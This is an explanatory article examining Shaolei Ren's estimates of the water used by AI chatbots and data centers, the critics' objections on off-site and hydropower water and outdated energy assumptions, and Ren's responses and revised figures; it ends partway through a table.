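# Criticism of Shaolei Ren's estimates of AI water use, and Ren's responses

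## Ren's estimates and how they are calculated

Data centers, which house the servers behind chatbots and other online services, use water in two main ways: many evaporate it to get rid of heat, and the power plants that supply their electricity also evaporate water. Shaolei Ren, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Riverside, was publishing research on this water use by 2014. His research reached a wide public only in April 2023, when he and three co-authors posted a preprint that estimated the water needed to train and run GPT-3, the OpenAI language model whose successors powered ChatGPT. The popular claim that a chatbot "drinks" a bottle of water comes from this paper, which also put the verb in quotation marks.

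Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) have since changed some of the numbers in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. They revised the preprint in January 2025, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, published the final article in July 2025. The revised preprint and the article use the same formula and give essentially the same estimates.

### What counts as water use

"Water use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is water taken from a river, lake, aquifer or public supply, whether or not it later returns there. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Ren's per-response figures all measure consumption. Withdrawal indicates how much users compete for the same source, while consumption indicates how much less water remains downstream. Li and colleagues cite U.S. averages of about 43.8 liters withdrawn and 3.1 liters consumed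 per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated. A newer study that Ren co-wrote, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), estimates that U.S. data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public water systems.

The paper also sorts water by where the loss happens, using categories borrowed from carbon accounting:

- On-site water (scope 1) is water used at the data center itself, mainly for cooling.
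- Off-site water (scope 2) is water used to generate the electricity that the data center buys.
- Supply-chain water (scope 3) is water used to make chips and servers, spread over their working life.

On-site and off-site water together make up operational water, which is the total behind the bottle.

### How the water evaporates

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Air or a liquid coolant first carries the heat away from the chips without evaporating any water. A heat exchanger then transfers it to water that flows to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates into the outside air. This cools the rest, which returns to the heat exchanger to pick up more heat. Evaporation leaves minerals and salts behind, so operators can reuse the water only about three to ten times before discharging it. They then top up the tower with clean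 fresh water, often drinking water. When the added water is of good quality, roughly 80% of it evaporates.

The amount of water a data center evaporates depends on its equipment and the weather. Google's data centers evaporate about 1 liter per kilowatt-hour of server energy, averaged over the year, while a large commercial data center in Arizona evaporated 9 liters per kilowatt-hour in summer. Some operators cool with outside air and need water only when that air is very hot or very dry. Others install dry coolers, which use no water on site. Dry coolers typically need more electricity, so extra water use at power plants can offset some of the saving.

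Coal, nuclear and many gas plants drive turbines with steam, then cool the steam back into liquid. Many use cooling towers, which lose water just as a data center's towers do. This loss is measured by the electricity water factor, which the papers call EWIF, in liters of water consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. Each power source has its own factor, which for hydropower covers evaporation from reservoirs. A region's factor is the average across its sources, weighted by how much electricity each one supplies.

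### The formula and a worked example

Li and colleagues combine these pieces as follows:

water = server energy × (WUE + PUE × electricity water factor)

WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the servers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.17 means that cooling, power losses and other overheads add 17% to the servers' demand. PUE multiplies only the electricity water factor because power plants supply the whole building, and WUE already counts all the cooling water per kilowatt-hour of server energy.

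For one GPT-3 response at an average Microsoft data center in the United States, the calculation runs:

- On-site water: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 L/kWh = 2.2 mL
- Off-site water: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 L/kWh = 14.7 mL
- Total: 16.9 mL

At that rate, a 500 mL bottle covers roughly 30 responses. About 87% of the water evaporates at power plants and reservoirs rather than at the data center. The estimate is based on a request with up to about 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output, which is closer to pasting in a two-page document and asking for a summary than to typing a one-line question.

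None of the inputs was measured on ChatGPT itself. Ren's team chose GPT-3 because OpenAI trained and ran it in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft publishes annual average WUE and PUE values for each location. For sites still under construction in July 2023, the team used Microsoft's projections. The electricity water factors come from a 2020 guide by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, which applies one method to every region. Its U.S. value of 3.14 liters is low compared with the 4.35 liters in a December 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The remaining input, 0.004 kWh per response, is an assumption based on a per-page figure OpenAI gave in 2020. It is the weakest of the four inputs and the most important, because the water estimate is proportional to it. If the true energy use is half as large, the water use is also half as large.

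### Why the answer depends on the place

OpenAI has not disclosed where it trained GPT-3, so the authors ran the same calculation for each Microsoft location with usable data. A selection of their results shows how far the answer moves when the model and the energy per response stay fixed:

| Location | On-site water per response (mL) | Off-site water per response (mL) | Total (mL) | Responses per 500 mL |
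|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 70.4 |
| Texas | 1.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 65.9 |
| Virginia | 0.6 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 43.7 |
| U.S. average | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 29.6 |
| Indonesia (projected) | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 25.5 |
| Arizona | 6.5 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 16.7 |
| Washington State | 3.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 10.5 |

The paper's range of a bottle of water for "roughly 10-50 medium-length responses" comes from this spread. The headline range is slightly narrower than the table's, because a bottle covers more than 65 responses in both Texas and Ireland. Most of the variation comes from the electricity grid. Washington State's electricity water factor is more than six times Ireland's, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between their totals. *How much water does AI consume?*, an explainer on the OECD's AI website, gives the same spread as 1.8 to 12 liters per kilowatt-hour across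 Microsoft's sites.

The paper adds that the result depends on time as well as location, since cooling towers evaporate more water in hot, humid weather and grids change their fuel mix by the hour. The table doesn't show this variation because its inputs are annual averages. Annual averages also don't show how much water a data center draws on its day of highest use. For that, Han and colleagues use the peaking factor, which is a user's highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. They find that for data centers it often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10.

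### Training and manufacturing

The paper estimates the water used to train GPT-3 separately from the water used to answer prompts. It applies the same formula to a 2021 estimate of the electricity used in training, 1,287 megawatt-hours. At U.S. average values, the result is 5.4 million liters, of which about 700,000 evaporated on site. The total would have been 2.3 million liters in Ireland and 15.3 million in Washington State.

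The smaller figure, 700,000 liters, became famous first. In the university's press release, *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water*, Danelski (2023) compared it to the water used to make about 370 BMW cars. Writers still quote it beside the bottle estimate, as *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) does, although the 700,000 liters covers only on-site water and the bottle estimate also includes water used by power plants.

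The per-response figure excludes the water used in training. The effect of including it depends on how many responses a model gives before its owner retires it. On the paper's assumptions, training GPT-3 took as much energy as generating about 320 million responses. The training water would add 5.4 mL to each response if spread over a billion responses, raising the U.S. average by about a third, but only about 0.05 mL if spread over a hundred billion.

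The GPT-3 estimate also leaves out supply-chain water for lack of public data, and the size of this omission is unknown. The calculation itself would be simple, dividing the water used to make the servers over their lifespan and assigning each period of use its share. In an interview with Nabiha Syed, in *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, Ren said his "gut feeling" was that including supply-chain water would raise the total tenfold or more. Because the published figure covers only operational water use, it should not be compared directly with full life-cycle figures for other products.

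### From a bottle per conversation to a bottle per question

Ren's range for how many exchanges use a bottle of water has changed over time. In the April 2023 interview with Syed, he said a bottle covered "a short conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers." Danelski used the same range, as did Frost (2023) in *ChatGPT ‘drinks’ a bottle of fresh water* for Euronews. By September, the range was 5 to 50 prompts in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), and it was 10 to 50 responses in the later versions of the paper. In every version, a bottle covers at least several exchanges.

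Ren's estimate was for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions, but much of the coverage lost that detail. Tom's Hardware's *Just Five ChatGPT Queries Can Use 16oz of Water, Say Researchers* has only the low end of the range in its headline and gives the full range in the article. Other writers mentioned a conversation but not its length. Gizmodo likened an average user's "conversational exchange" to dumping a large bottle of water on the ground, and Indiana University's Indiana Geological and Water Survey attributed one bottle to "a single conversation" in its leaflet *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*. Readers who don't know the length of Ren's conversation will probably imagine one or two questions.

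In September 2024, the *Washington Post* published a separate estimate, which Ren had calculated for the newer GPT-4: 519 mL for a single 100-word email. The claim that one request uses a bottle of water therefore has some basis in Ren's own work. But writers soon confused the new estimate with those in the older paper. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, attributed the email figure to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, which contains no such estimate. UVA Library's *AI is not going away; here's how to use it sustainably* applied it to GPT-3. In 2026, BGR's *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* reported that, according to the published article, one medium-sized GPT-3 query takes 500 mL. The published article's U.S. average is 16.9 mL, about a thirtieth of that.

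In *Is AI destroying the planet?*, an episode of a London School of Economics podcast, presenter Anna Bevan asked ChatGPT how much water it uses. She received the answer "around 500 milliliters" per interaction and concluded that she had just poured away a small bottle of water to get one question answered.

The writer Andy Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, lists eleven outlets and organizations that repeated the bottle-per-email claim or something close to it, including *Newsweek* and the fact-checking site Snopes. He is also the most prominent critic of the estimates themselves. Correcting the headlines would not answer the critics' objections, which are that most of the water in Ren's totals evaporates at power plants and reservoirs and should not count as AI's water use, that the energy assumptions are out of date, and that even a correct figure per response is trivial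 compared with the water people use every day.

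## Whether water used at power plants should be counted

The objection to counting off-site water has three premises:

1. Most of the water in Ren's estimates evaporates away from the data center.
2. Readers take the whole amount for water used at the data center.
3. Much of the off-site water evaporates from reservoirs, and would do so whether or not a data center bought the electricity.

In Ren's own figures, the off-site share of water use is more than half at every location that Li and colleagues list, ranging from 61% in Indonesia to 100% in India.

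Some readers and reporters have also misread the figure as covering only water used at data centers. The introduction to Inside Climate News' *AI Is Everywhere Now—and It's Sucking Up a Lot of Water*, an interview with Ren, attributes a bottle of water per 100-word email to "the cooling that's needed at data centers." Masley writes that many people who saw only the *Washington Post*'s graphic made the same mistake, although the article clearly stated that much of the water was off-site. Ren's paper lists on-site and off-site water in separate columns, so the misreading is a reason to label the figure more clearly rather than to reduce the total.

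Whether to count reservoir evaporation matters most in Washington State, which gets about 65% of its electricity from hydroelectric dams. Masley calculates that leaving out evaporation from the lakes and rivers behind the dams would cut the state's figure from 47.5 mL per response, the highest in Ren's table, to about 5.5 mL, most of it on-site water. That would be below the table's current lowest figure, Ireland's 7.1 mL. For the U.S. grid as a whole, Masley attributes roughly half of the water consumed per kilowatt-hour to reservoir evaporation.

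In *The AI water issue is fake*, Masley calls it standard practice to count both on-site and off-site water. He gives the example of a digital clock, which uses no water itself but accounts for about 0.2 liters a day at power plants. It is therefore possible to count off-site water without counting hydropower in the way that produces the Washington figure.

### Ren's case for counting it

Ren's argument starts from carbon accounting, in which companies already report the emissions from electricity they buy as scope 2, even though a power company burns the fuel. Li and colleagues define their water scopes the same way, holding data centers accountable for the water used to generate their electricity. They note that the "model cards" developers publish to document AI models routinely include carbon emissions but omit water.

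They also cite two precedents. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report for the U.S. Department of Energy treats off-site water as part of the "true water cost of data centers." Meta includes it in its sustainability reports. Its 2023 figures work out to 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour across its data centers worldwide, higher than the U.S. average of 3.14 liters in Ren's calculation. Li and colleagues recommend that all companies report off-site water as standard practice.

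The comparison with carbon is more useful for assigning responsibility than for measuring harm. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a power plant emits it, while the effect of losing a liter of water depends on the river or aquifer it came from. Ren acknowledges this in later writing. Han and colleagues describe off-site water as mostly non-potable and "not directly relevant to public water supply," and leave it out of their study of water utilities, but they still consider it important for measuring the effect on regional watersheds.

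Ren and Amy Luers, a sustainability scientist at Microsoft, made a similar distinction in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in September 2025. Their article, which Telkom University reposted as *The Real Story on AI's Water Use and How to Tackle It* (2025), says that off-site water often makes up 80% or more of the total. Ren and Luers write that power plants typically don't take this water from municipal systems, but that their use can still strain rivers, aquifers and ecosystems where water is scarce. Picturing the total as bottles of drinking water is therefore misleading for most of it, even if the volume is right.

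The two kinds of water use also affect different places. Guidi and Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, mapped 472 large American facilities. On-site use overlaps with water stress mainly in western and south-central river basins. Off-site use is concentrated in a few grid regions, often in the East, and three of the 24 regions that host these facilities account for 59% of it. A single figure per response doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Guidi and Dominici want both counted but reported separately, because local water managers can influence cooling, while utilities and regulators decide how a region generates its electricity.

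Ren's most practical argument concerns cooling. Because dry coolers usually need more electricity, a company that tracks only on-site water may overstate what it saves by installing them. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, that on-site metrics alone cannot establish a data center's environmental impact. The size of the electricity penalty varies:

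- Han and colleagues cite company disclosures in which cooling with water can cut electricity use by 25% to 35%, especially in summer.
- Over a full year, they find a smaller difference between two Nevada data centers run by the same company. The one that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has a PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher.
- Ren and Luers put the saving from water cooling at about 10%.

Suppose a data center with the U.S. average values switches to dry cooling and its electricity use rises by 10%. By Ren's formula, it saves 0.55 liters of water on site for each kilowatt-hour of server energy, but power plants consume another 0.37 liters, which cancels about two-thirds of the saving. This trade-off may weaken as equipment changes. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, notes that new AI servers can run with much warmer coolant, which may make dry cooling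 energy-efficient in many climates.

If a data center is responsible for the water used to make its electricity, then by the same reasoning it is responsible for the water used to make its chips. Ren accepts this. Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain, but the data are poor, and Masanet found that only five of 31 studies had any numbers for supply-chain water. Li and colleagues call for further research and leave supply-chain water out of their per-response estimate.

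### How the estimate counts hydropower

The case for counting hydropower this way is much weaker. Analysts have no agreed method for calculating how much water a hydroelectric plant consumes, and Masanet identifies two choices that largely determine the result. The first is whether to count all the water that evaporates from the reservoir (gross evaporation) or to subtract what the land and river would have lost without the dam (net evaporation). The second is how much of the loss to assign to electricity when the reservoir also provides irrigation, flood control or recreation.

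For U.S. hydropower, using gross evaporation and assigning all of it to electricity gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. Using net evaporation and dividing it equally among the reservoir's uses gives 4.32 liters. The roughly twentyfold difference comes from the accounting method, since the same amount of water evaporates in both cases.

The World Resources Institute guide behind Ren's factors uses gross evaporation and assigns all of it to hydropower, according to Masanet. (The figure of 84 liters comes from a different study, so the guide's own value may differ.) Li and colleagues disclose that they include hydropower, but they describe the water as coming from "increased water evaporation rates," which suggests net evaporation, while their source uses gross.

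Of the studies in Masanet's review that estimate off-site water, 85% neither acknowledge hydropower's contribution nor explain how they count it. Masanet scored each study from 1 to 3 on a list of good practices, and transparency about hydropower had the lowest average, 1.2. Ren's paper scored 1 on it, but 3 on defining its terms, documenting its electricity factors and making its results replicable.

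Li and colleagues defend the guide by saying that it uses the same method everywhere and gives a comparatively low U.S. average. Neither reason shows how much reservoir evaporation should be attributed to electricity. Using one method makes locations easier to compare, but it also makes any overstatement largest where hydropower is most common.

Whether to count reservoir evaporation depends on the purpose of the estimate. An analyst estimating how much water use a new data center adds should generally leave it out, because evaporation from an existing lake depends on its surface area and the weather. The extra demand consumes water at the plants that increase their output. An analyst dividing the power sector's existing water use among its customers has to assign the evaporation to someone, and electricity buyers can reasonably take a share, but assigning them all of it makes little sense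 when farms and cities also rely on the reservoir. Masley's assumption that the dams would exist anyway is plausible for old American dams with several uses, but it would not hold for a dam built to meet new demand for electricity.

The choice can reverse advice on whether to use dry cooling. With Ren's factor for Washington State, a switch to dry cooling that raised electricity use by 10% would save 0.95 liters on site per kilowatt-hour of server energy but add 1.09 liters off-site, so it would appear to increase total water use. If Masley's 5.5 mL is right, the switch would add only about 0.04 liters off-site, and nearly all of the on-site saving would remain.

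The effect on the U.S. average is smaller. The table below shows the results of Ren's formula with different factors but the same energy per response, WUE and PUE.

| Source of the U.S. electricity water factor | Factor (L/kWh) | Off-site water per response (mL) | Total (mL) | Responses per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | 4.35 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 22 |
| World Resources Institute, 2020 (Ren's choice) | 3.14 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 30 |
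| Guidi and Dominici, with hydropower | 1.95 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 44 |
| Half of Ren's factor, following Masley | 1.57 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 52 |
| Guidi and Dominici, without hydropower | 1.11 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 68 |

The fall from 16.9 mL to 7.4 mL comes from both a change in method and the removal of hydropower. Guidi and Dominici combine the fuel mix of each grid region with published values for each type of power plant, and their average reflects where large data centers are located. Comparing their two rows better isolates the effect of removing hydropower, which lowers the total from 11.3 mL to 7.4 mL, or by about a third.

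Even in the lowest row, 5.2 mL of the 7.4 mL is used off-site. Guidi and Dominici find that, for the facilities they mapped, setting hydropower's water use to zero cuts off-site water use by 43% but still leaves it at 63% of the total. The hydropower objection therefore justifies a lower estimate, but not one that covers only the data center.

### The projection for 2027

Off-site water has an even larger effect on Ren's best-known global figure. Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027, which they say is four to six times Denmark's annual withdrawal or about half of the United Kingdom's. Power plants account for about 98% of the projected withdrawal.

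The calculation begins with an outside projection that AI will use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2027. The authors add 10% for cooling and other overheads, then multiply by the U.S. average withdrawal of 43.83 liters per kilowatt-hour. The results are:

| | On-site (billion m³) | Off-site (billion m³) | Total (billion m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 0.11–0.16 | 4.10–6.46 | 4.2–6.6 |
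| Consumption | 0.09–0.14 | 0.29–0.46 | 0.38–0.60 |

About 9% of the water withdrawn would be consumed. The rest would return to its source, mostly after passing through a power plant's cooling system. On-site consumption, which many readers probably imagine when they hear that AI uses water, would be about 2% of the headline figure.

The comparison with Denmark is valid because both figures measure withdrawal. The authors say they made no similar comparison for consumption because their source, the CIA, doesn't publish national consumption figures. Withdrawal also matters because, as Han and colleagues point out, it can affect immediate availability and downstream water quality, and regulators issue permits based on it. But the paper's abstract gives only the withdrawal projection, without the consumption figure or the power plants' share. A reader who knows that the bottle estimate measures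 consumption could easily assume that the projection does too.

Hydropower doesn't affect the withdrawal figure because Li and colleagues chose a U.S. government factor that leaves it out. The World Resources Institute's guide counts water passing through a dam's turbines as withdrawn, which would have given a far higher factor of 386 liters per kilowatt-hour. Li and colleagues' consumption figure includes reservoirs, and using the 1.11-liter factor would roughly halve it, to between 0.19 and 0.30 billion cubic meters.

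The paper calls its projection conservative because the Department of Energy report expects AI servers in the United States alone to use 150 to 300 terawatt-hours in 2028. Higher electricity use would raise every number in the table but leave the proportions the same.

### The dispute over Google's figure for Gemini

In August 2025, Google estimated that a median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 mL of water, or about five drops (Vahdat and Dean, 2025, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*). The energy figure includes idle machines and data center overheads. The water figure comes from Google's average WUE, so it covers only on-site water.

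Ren objected that Google had left out off-site water. "They're just hiding the critical information," Ren said in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, by Calma in The Verge. Google had described its result as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" and cited 50 mL from Ren's research. That compared Google's on-site water with Ren's operational total, and with the top of Ren's range rather than the U.S. average. According to PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'*, Ren and another researcher, Alex de Vries-Gao, also objected that Google had compared a median with averages and had not shown how it arrived at the median.

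Google rejected the criticism, calling the UC Riverside research "flawed" in a statement quoted in ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*. The company said that general assumptions suit high-level estimates but obscure precise benchmarking. This defends Google's use of its own measurements, but it doesn't explain why the company compared totals with different scopes. ITdaily also reported that, according to Ren, a Gemini prompt would use 50 mL once off-site water was included, but that figure came from Ren's work on GPT-3.

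In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley complains that The Verge accused Google of leaving out off-site water but never told readers how much there was. He calculates a total of 1.62 mL, using 0.3 watt-hours and 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour. He also argues that Google was not deceptive about its scope, since it clearly defined the figure as cooling water, but he agrees with Ren that Google's comparison with earlier estimates was misleading.

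Ren's electricity water factor gives a somewhat lower total:

- On-site water, as reported by Google: 0.26 mL
- Off-site water: 0.24 Wh × 3.14 L/kWh = 0.75 mL
- Total: about 1.0 mL

Google's energy figure already includes overheads, so it isn't multiplied by PUE again. The total would be about 0.5 mL with the factor that excludes hydropower and about 1.3 mL with Berkeley Lab's.

Ren was right that Google's figure leaves out most of the operational water, which is used at power plants. Adding that water at Ren's rate per kilowatt-hour makes the total about four times as large. But Ren's U.S. average for GPT-3, 16.9 mL, is 65 times Google's published figure and about 17 times the larger total. Most of the remaining gap comes from Ren's higher energy assumption, which is 4.7 watt-hours per response with overheads included, nearly 20 times what Google reports for a median Gemini prompt.

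## Whether the energy assumptions behind the estimates are out of date

Critics object to two energy figures. Li and colleagues assume 0.004 kWh, or 4 watt-hours (Wh), per GPT-3 response, and Ren defended that value as conservative in January 2025. The *Washington Post*'s estimate of a bottle of water per GPT-4 email assumes 140 Wh, a figure Ren no longer applies to current chatbots.

### The 4 watt-hours for a GPT-3 response

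OpenAI estimated in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 that generating 100 pages of text takes roughly 0.4 kWh of electricity, or 4 Wh per page. It gave this as an order-of-magnitude figure, without a source. Li and colleagues use the same 4 Wh for one response.

Goedecke pointed out in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml* (October 2024) that a page is longer than a response. The objection is fair, but its effect is modest, because the response that Ren's team assumed fills about a third to three-fifths of a 500-word page, and the model also uses energy to read the prompt.

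Goedecke then divides the popular figure of 500 mL per conversation by ten twice. The first cut reflects the length of a typical conversation, which Goedecke puts at one or two pages. It mainly corrects a common misreading of Ren's estimate, in which 500 mL already covered 10 to 50 responses. The second cut reflects more efficient models and does apply to Ren's figure, but the evidence for it is indirect. Outside estimates gave GPT-3.5 about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and the newer GPT-4o ran at a similar speed to GPT-3.5. Goedecke concedes that the original GPT-4 and the early reasoning model o1-preview used more power.

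Ren's team answered this kind of criticism in the January 2025 revision, writing that actual water use "could be several times higher" than their estimate because newer measurements showed higher energy use even for smaller models. They cited about 10 Wh per medium-sized request for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and about 16 Wh for Falcon-180B, which is close to GPT-3 in size.

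Both values come from *DynamoLLM*, a study by the University of Illinois and Microsoft. Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran open models on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. At the highest clock speed, they list 6.45 Wh for Llama-3-70B and 10.34 Wh for Falcon-180B, counting only the GPUs. If GPUs account for 65% of a server's energy, the whole server uses 9.9 and 15.9 Wh, which match Ren's numbers. Masley objects that this setup is the least efficient in the study, but Stojkovic and colleagues treat it as standard practice, so Ren had a good reason to choose it.

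However, the study never says that these are watt-hours *per request*, and its other numbers rule that reading out:

- The server processed 2,000 input tokens (word fragments) per second.
- A medium-sized request has fewer than 1,024 input tokens, so the server handled about two requests per second or more.
- At 6.45 Wh each, the GPUs would have drawn at least 45 kilowatts.
- The study's own power measurements show eight GPUs drawing about 5 kilowatts at most.

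By those numbers, a medium-sized request to Llama-3-70B used at most about 0.7 Wh of GPU energy, or 1.1 Wh for the whole server. It is unclear what the listed values measure, but they cannot support Ren's claim that 4 Wh was conservative.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a later Microsoft paper that shares an author with *DynamoLLM*, also gives lower figures than Ren's. It estimates a median of 0.09 Wh per ordinary query for Llama-3.1-70B, less than a hundredth of Ren's 10 Wh. For Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, it estimates 0.39 Wh, about a tenth of what Ren's team assumed for GPT-3.

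Everyone who wrote that paper works for Microsoft, and they assume busy, well-optimized servers. Ren doubts that real systems run this way. In the interview with Inside Climate News, Ren compared them to a 50-seat bus that usually carries five passengers, because companies have to answer users quickly and can't wait to fill every seat. The *DynamoLLM* data support the argument that servers are underused, but not by as much as Ren's comparison implies. Peak load was 1.7 times the average for a Microsoft conversation service and 2.8 times for a coding service. If Microsoft provided just enough servers for the peak, the average load would fill about 29 of the 50 seats for the conversation service and 18 for the coding service.

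Google's efficiency gains are stronger evidence for Ren's figure. In an email quoted in Sentient Media's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, Ren cites Google's report that a typical Gemini request became 33 times more energy-efficient between May 2024 and May 2025. Since a typical request used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, it would have used about 7.9 Wh a year earlier, nearly twice Ren's figure of 4 Wh for GPT-3. So 4 Wh was plausible for a large chatbot when critics began to challenge it, but it was badly out of date by July 2025, when *Communications of the ACM* published the article that still relied on it.

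### The 140 watt-hours for a GPT-4 email

The *Post*'s estimate of 519 mL of water per 100-word email is about 31 times Ren's U.S. average for a GPT-3 response. The higher energy assumption explains the whole increase, since the estimate assumes 140 Wh per email, 35 times the value for a GPT-3 response.

An estimate of 140 Wh for one email is not credible. Masley points out that GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so the email would occupy an entire server for 50 seconds. In practice, a server answers many prompts at once and spends a few seconds on each. Even the 7.9 Wh implied by Google's figures for May 2024 is about an eighteenth of 140 Wh.

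The *Post* did not explain how Ren arrived at the number, so Masley tried to reconstruct it. He started from Ren's statement on the podcast *Policy for the Planet* that writing two emails with GPT-4 could use enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 one mile. That is about 273 Wh, or 137 Wh per email. Ren also said that the estimate came from interpolating from small open models, and that people commonly believed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters.

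Masley assumes that the small model was Llama-3-70B, which Ren discussed in the same interview. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's energy use as 17 Wh per 500 words, or 5.1 Wh for a 150-word email. GPT-4's reported size is about 26 times Llama's, and 26 times 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh.

The match with 140 Wh is close, but it depends on assuming a 150-word email. Ren referred to emails of 100 to 200 words, for which the same calculation gives about 87 to 175 Wh.

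Masley then finds four errors in the reconstructed calculation:

| Supposed error | Overstatement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by all 1.8 trillion parameters when about 280 billion were active | 6× | Ren mentioned the 1.8 trillion; the scaling is inferred, and the active count comes from a leak |
| Scaling energy in proportion to output length | 1.5× | Inferred, and at odds with Ren's paper |
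| Starting from an inefficient test setup | 4–20× | Documented, but for other estimates |
| Presenting a 150-word estimate as a 100-word one | 1.5× | Inferred |

Multiplied together, they make the *Post*'s figure 54 to 270 times too high and leave 0.5 to 2.6 Wh for a GPT-4 email.

The first error would be the most serious. According to a 2023 leak that OpenAI has never confirmed, GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts," a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If so, its energy use would depend mainly on its 280 billion active parameters, four times Llama's 70 billion. Ren knew this principle. In a paper with Tomlinson, published six weeks after the *Post* article, he wrote that environmental impact is highly correlated with "the number of active parameters used for inference." Either Ren ignored the principle when he calculated the GPT-4 figure, or Masley's reconstruction is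 wrong at this step.

Ren's team probably did not make the second error. Masley supposes that they took 4.28 Wh for 350 tokens and scaled it to 8 Wh for a 660-token page. In the paper, 8 Wh is the GPU energy for a long output. Ren's team raises it by 25% to 10 Wh for a full page, then assumes that GPUs use 60% of a server's energy, which gives 17 Wh. *DynamoLLM* lists up to 7.12 Wh for a medium-length prompt with a long output on the similar Llama-2-70B, so 8 Wh is a natural reading of the source. If this error is left out, Masley's product falls to between 36 and 180, and the corrected energy rises to between 0.8 and 3.9 Wh.

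On the test setup, Masley relies on Oviedo and colleagues' finding that public estimates overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. That finding concerned figures from the International Energy Agency and AI Energy Score, a benchmarking project, which left out batching, in which a server processes many requests together. *DynamoLLM* used modern serving software that batches requests, so the range doesn't apply to it. But Masley, like Ren, mistakenly reads the *DynamoLLM* values as energy per request, and correcting this could lower the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

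The four factors also depend on one another, as Masley acknowledges. For example, the energy that batching saves depends on a model's size and design, so a range of savings measured on some models cannot simply be multiplied by a correction for another model's design.

Ren has since given a different source for the energy estimate. In the email to Sentient Media, Ren attributed it to EcoLogits, a project that tracks the energy use of AI services, "as of mid 2024." If so, Ren did not scale it up from Llama-3-70B, and Masley's corrections for output length no longer apply. Ren's podcast remark about interpolation might then describe EcoLogits' method. Masley's case that 140 Wh was far too high doesn't depend on which account is right.

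### Ren's revised figure of 15 mL

Ren now says that the GPT-4 estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based," and should not be used to describe ChatGPT in general or today's optimized systems, but maintains that it was the best estimate possible with the information available in 2024. In emails with Masley in May 2026, Ren estimated that an average chatbot response uses about 15 mL of water, roughly 5 mL of it on-site.

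This withdraws the estimate of a bottle per email, but it barely changes the older estimate, since 15 mL is close to the 16.9 mL that Li and colleagues calculated for GPT-3. With their U.S. factors, 15 mL corresponds to about 3.5 Wh of server energy, or 4.2 Wh with data center overheads. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, which also includes overheads, is about a seventeenth of the 4.2 Wh. With the same factors, only 2 mL of the 15 mL would be consumed on-site, so the on-site figure of 5 mL must rest on a different assumption about cooling.

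Masley's account of the emails doesn't explain how Ren arrived at the new figure, but Ren may have divided the 500 mL bottle by 33, the efficiency gain he cites from Google, which gives about 15 mL. If so, any error in the old figure carries over to the new one.

EcoLogits's calculator now gives 6.11 mL for an email written with ChatGPT 5.5, according to Sentient Media, 85 times less than the *Post*'s figure. Ren attributes the change to "methodological changes and newer data sources" and calls it broadly consistent with Google's 33-fold improvement. If efficiency improved 33-fold, the new methods and data would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

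Whether 15 mL is too high also depends on whether "average" refers to the mean or the median. A few long requests can raise the mean well above the median. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) describes a model in which the median request uses 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh. Google's figure is a median, so it is a poor guide to the total.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate the energy used by ordinary queries, with a median output of 300 tokens, and by long reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000. The table below converts these estimates to water use at Li and colleagues' U.S. rates, which come to 3.61 liters per kilowatt-hour of total data center electricity. The two averages include an extra 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking.

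| Case | Energy with overheads (Wh) | Operational water (mL) | Responses per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query, median | 0.31 | 1.1 | 446 |
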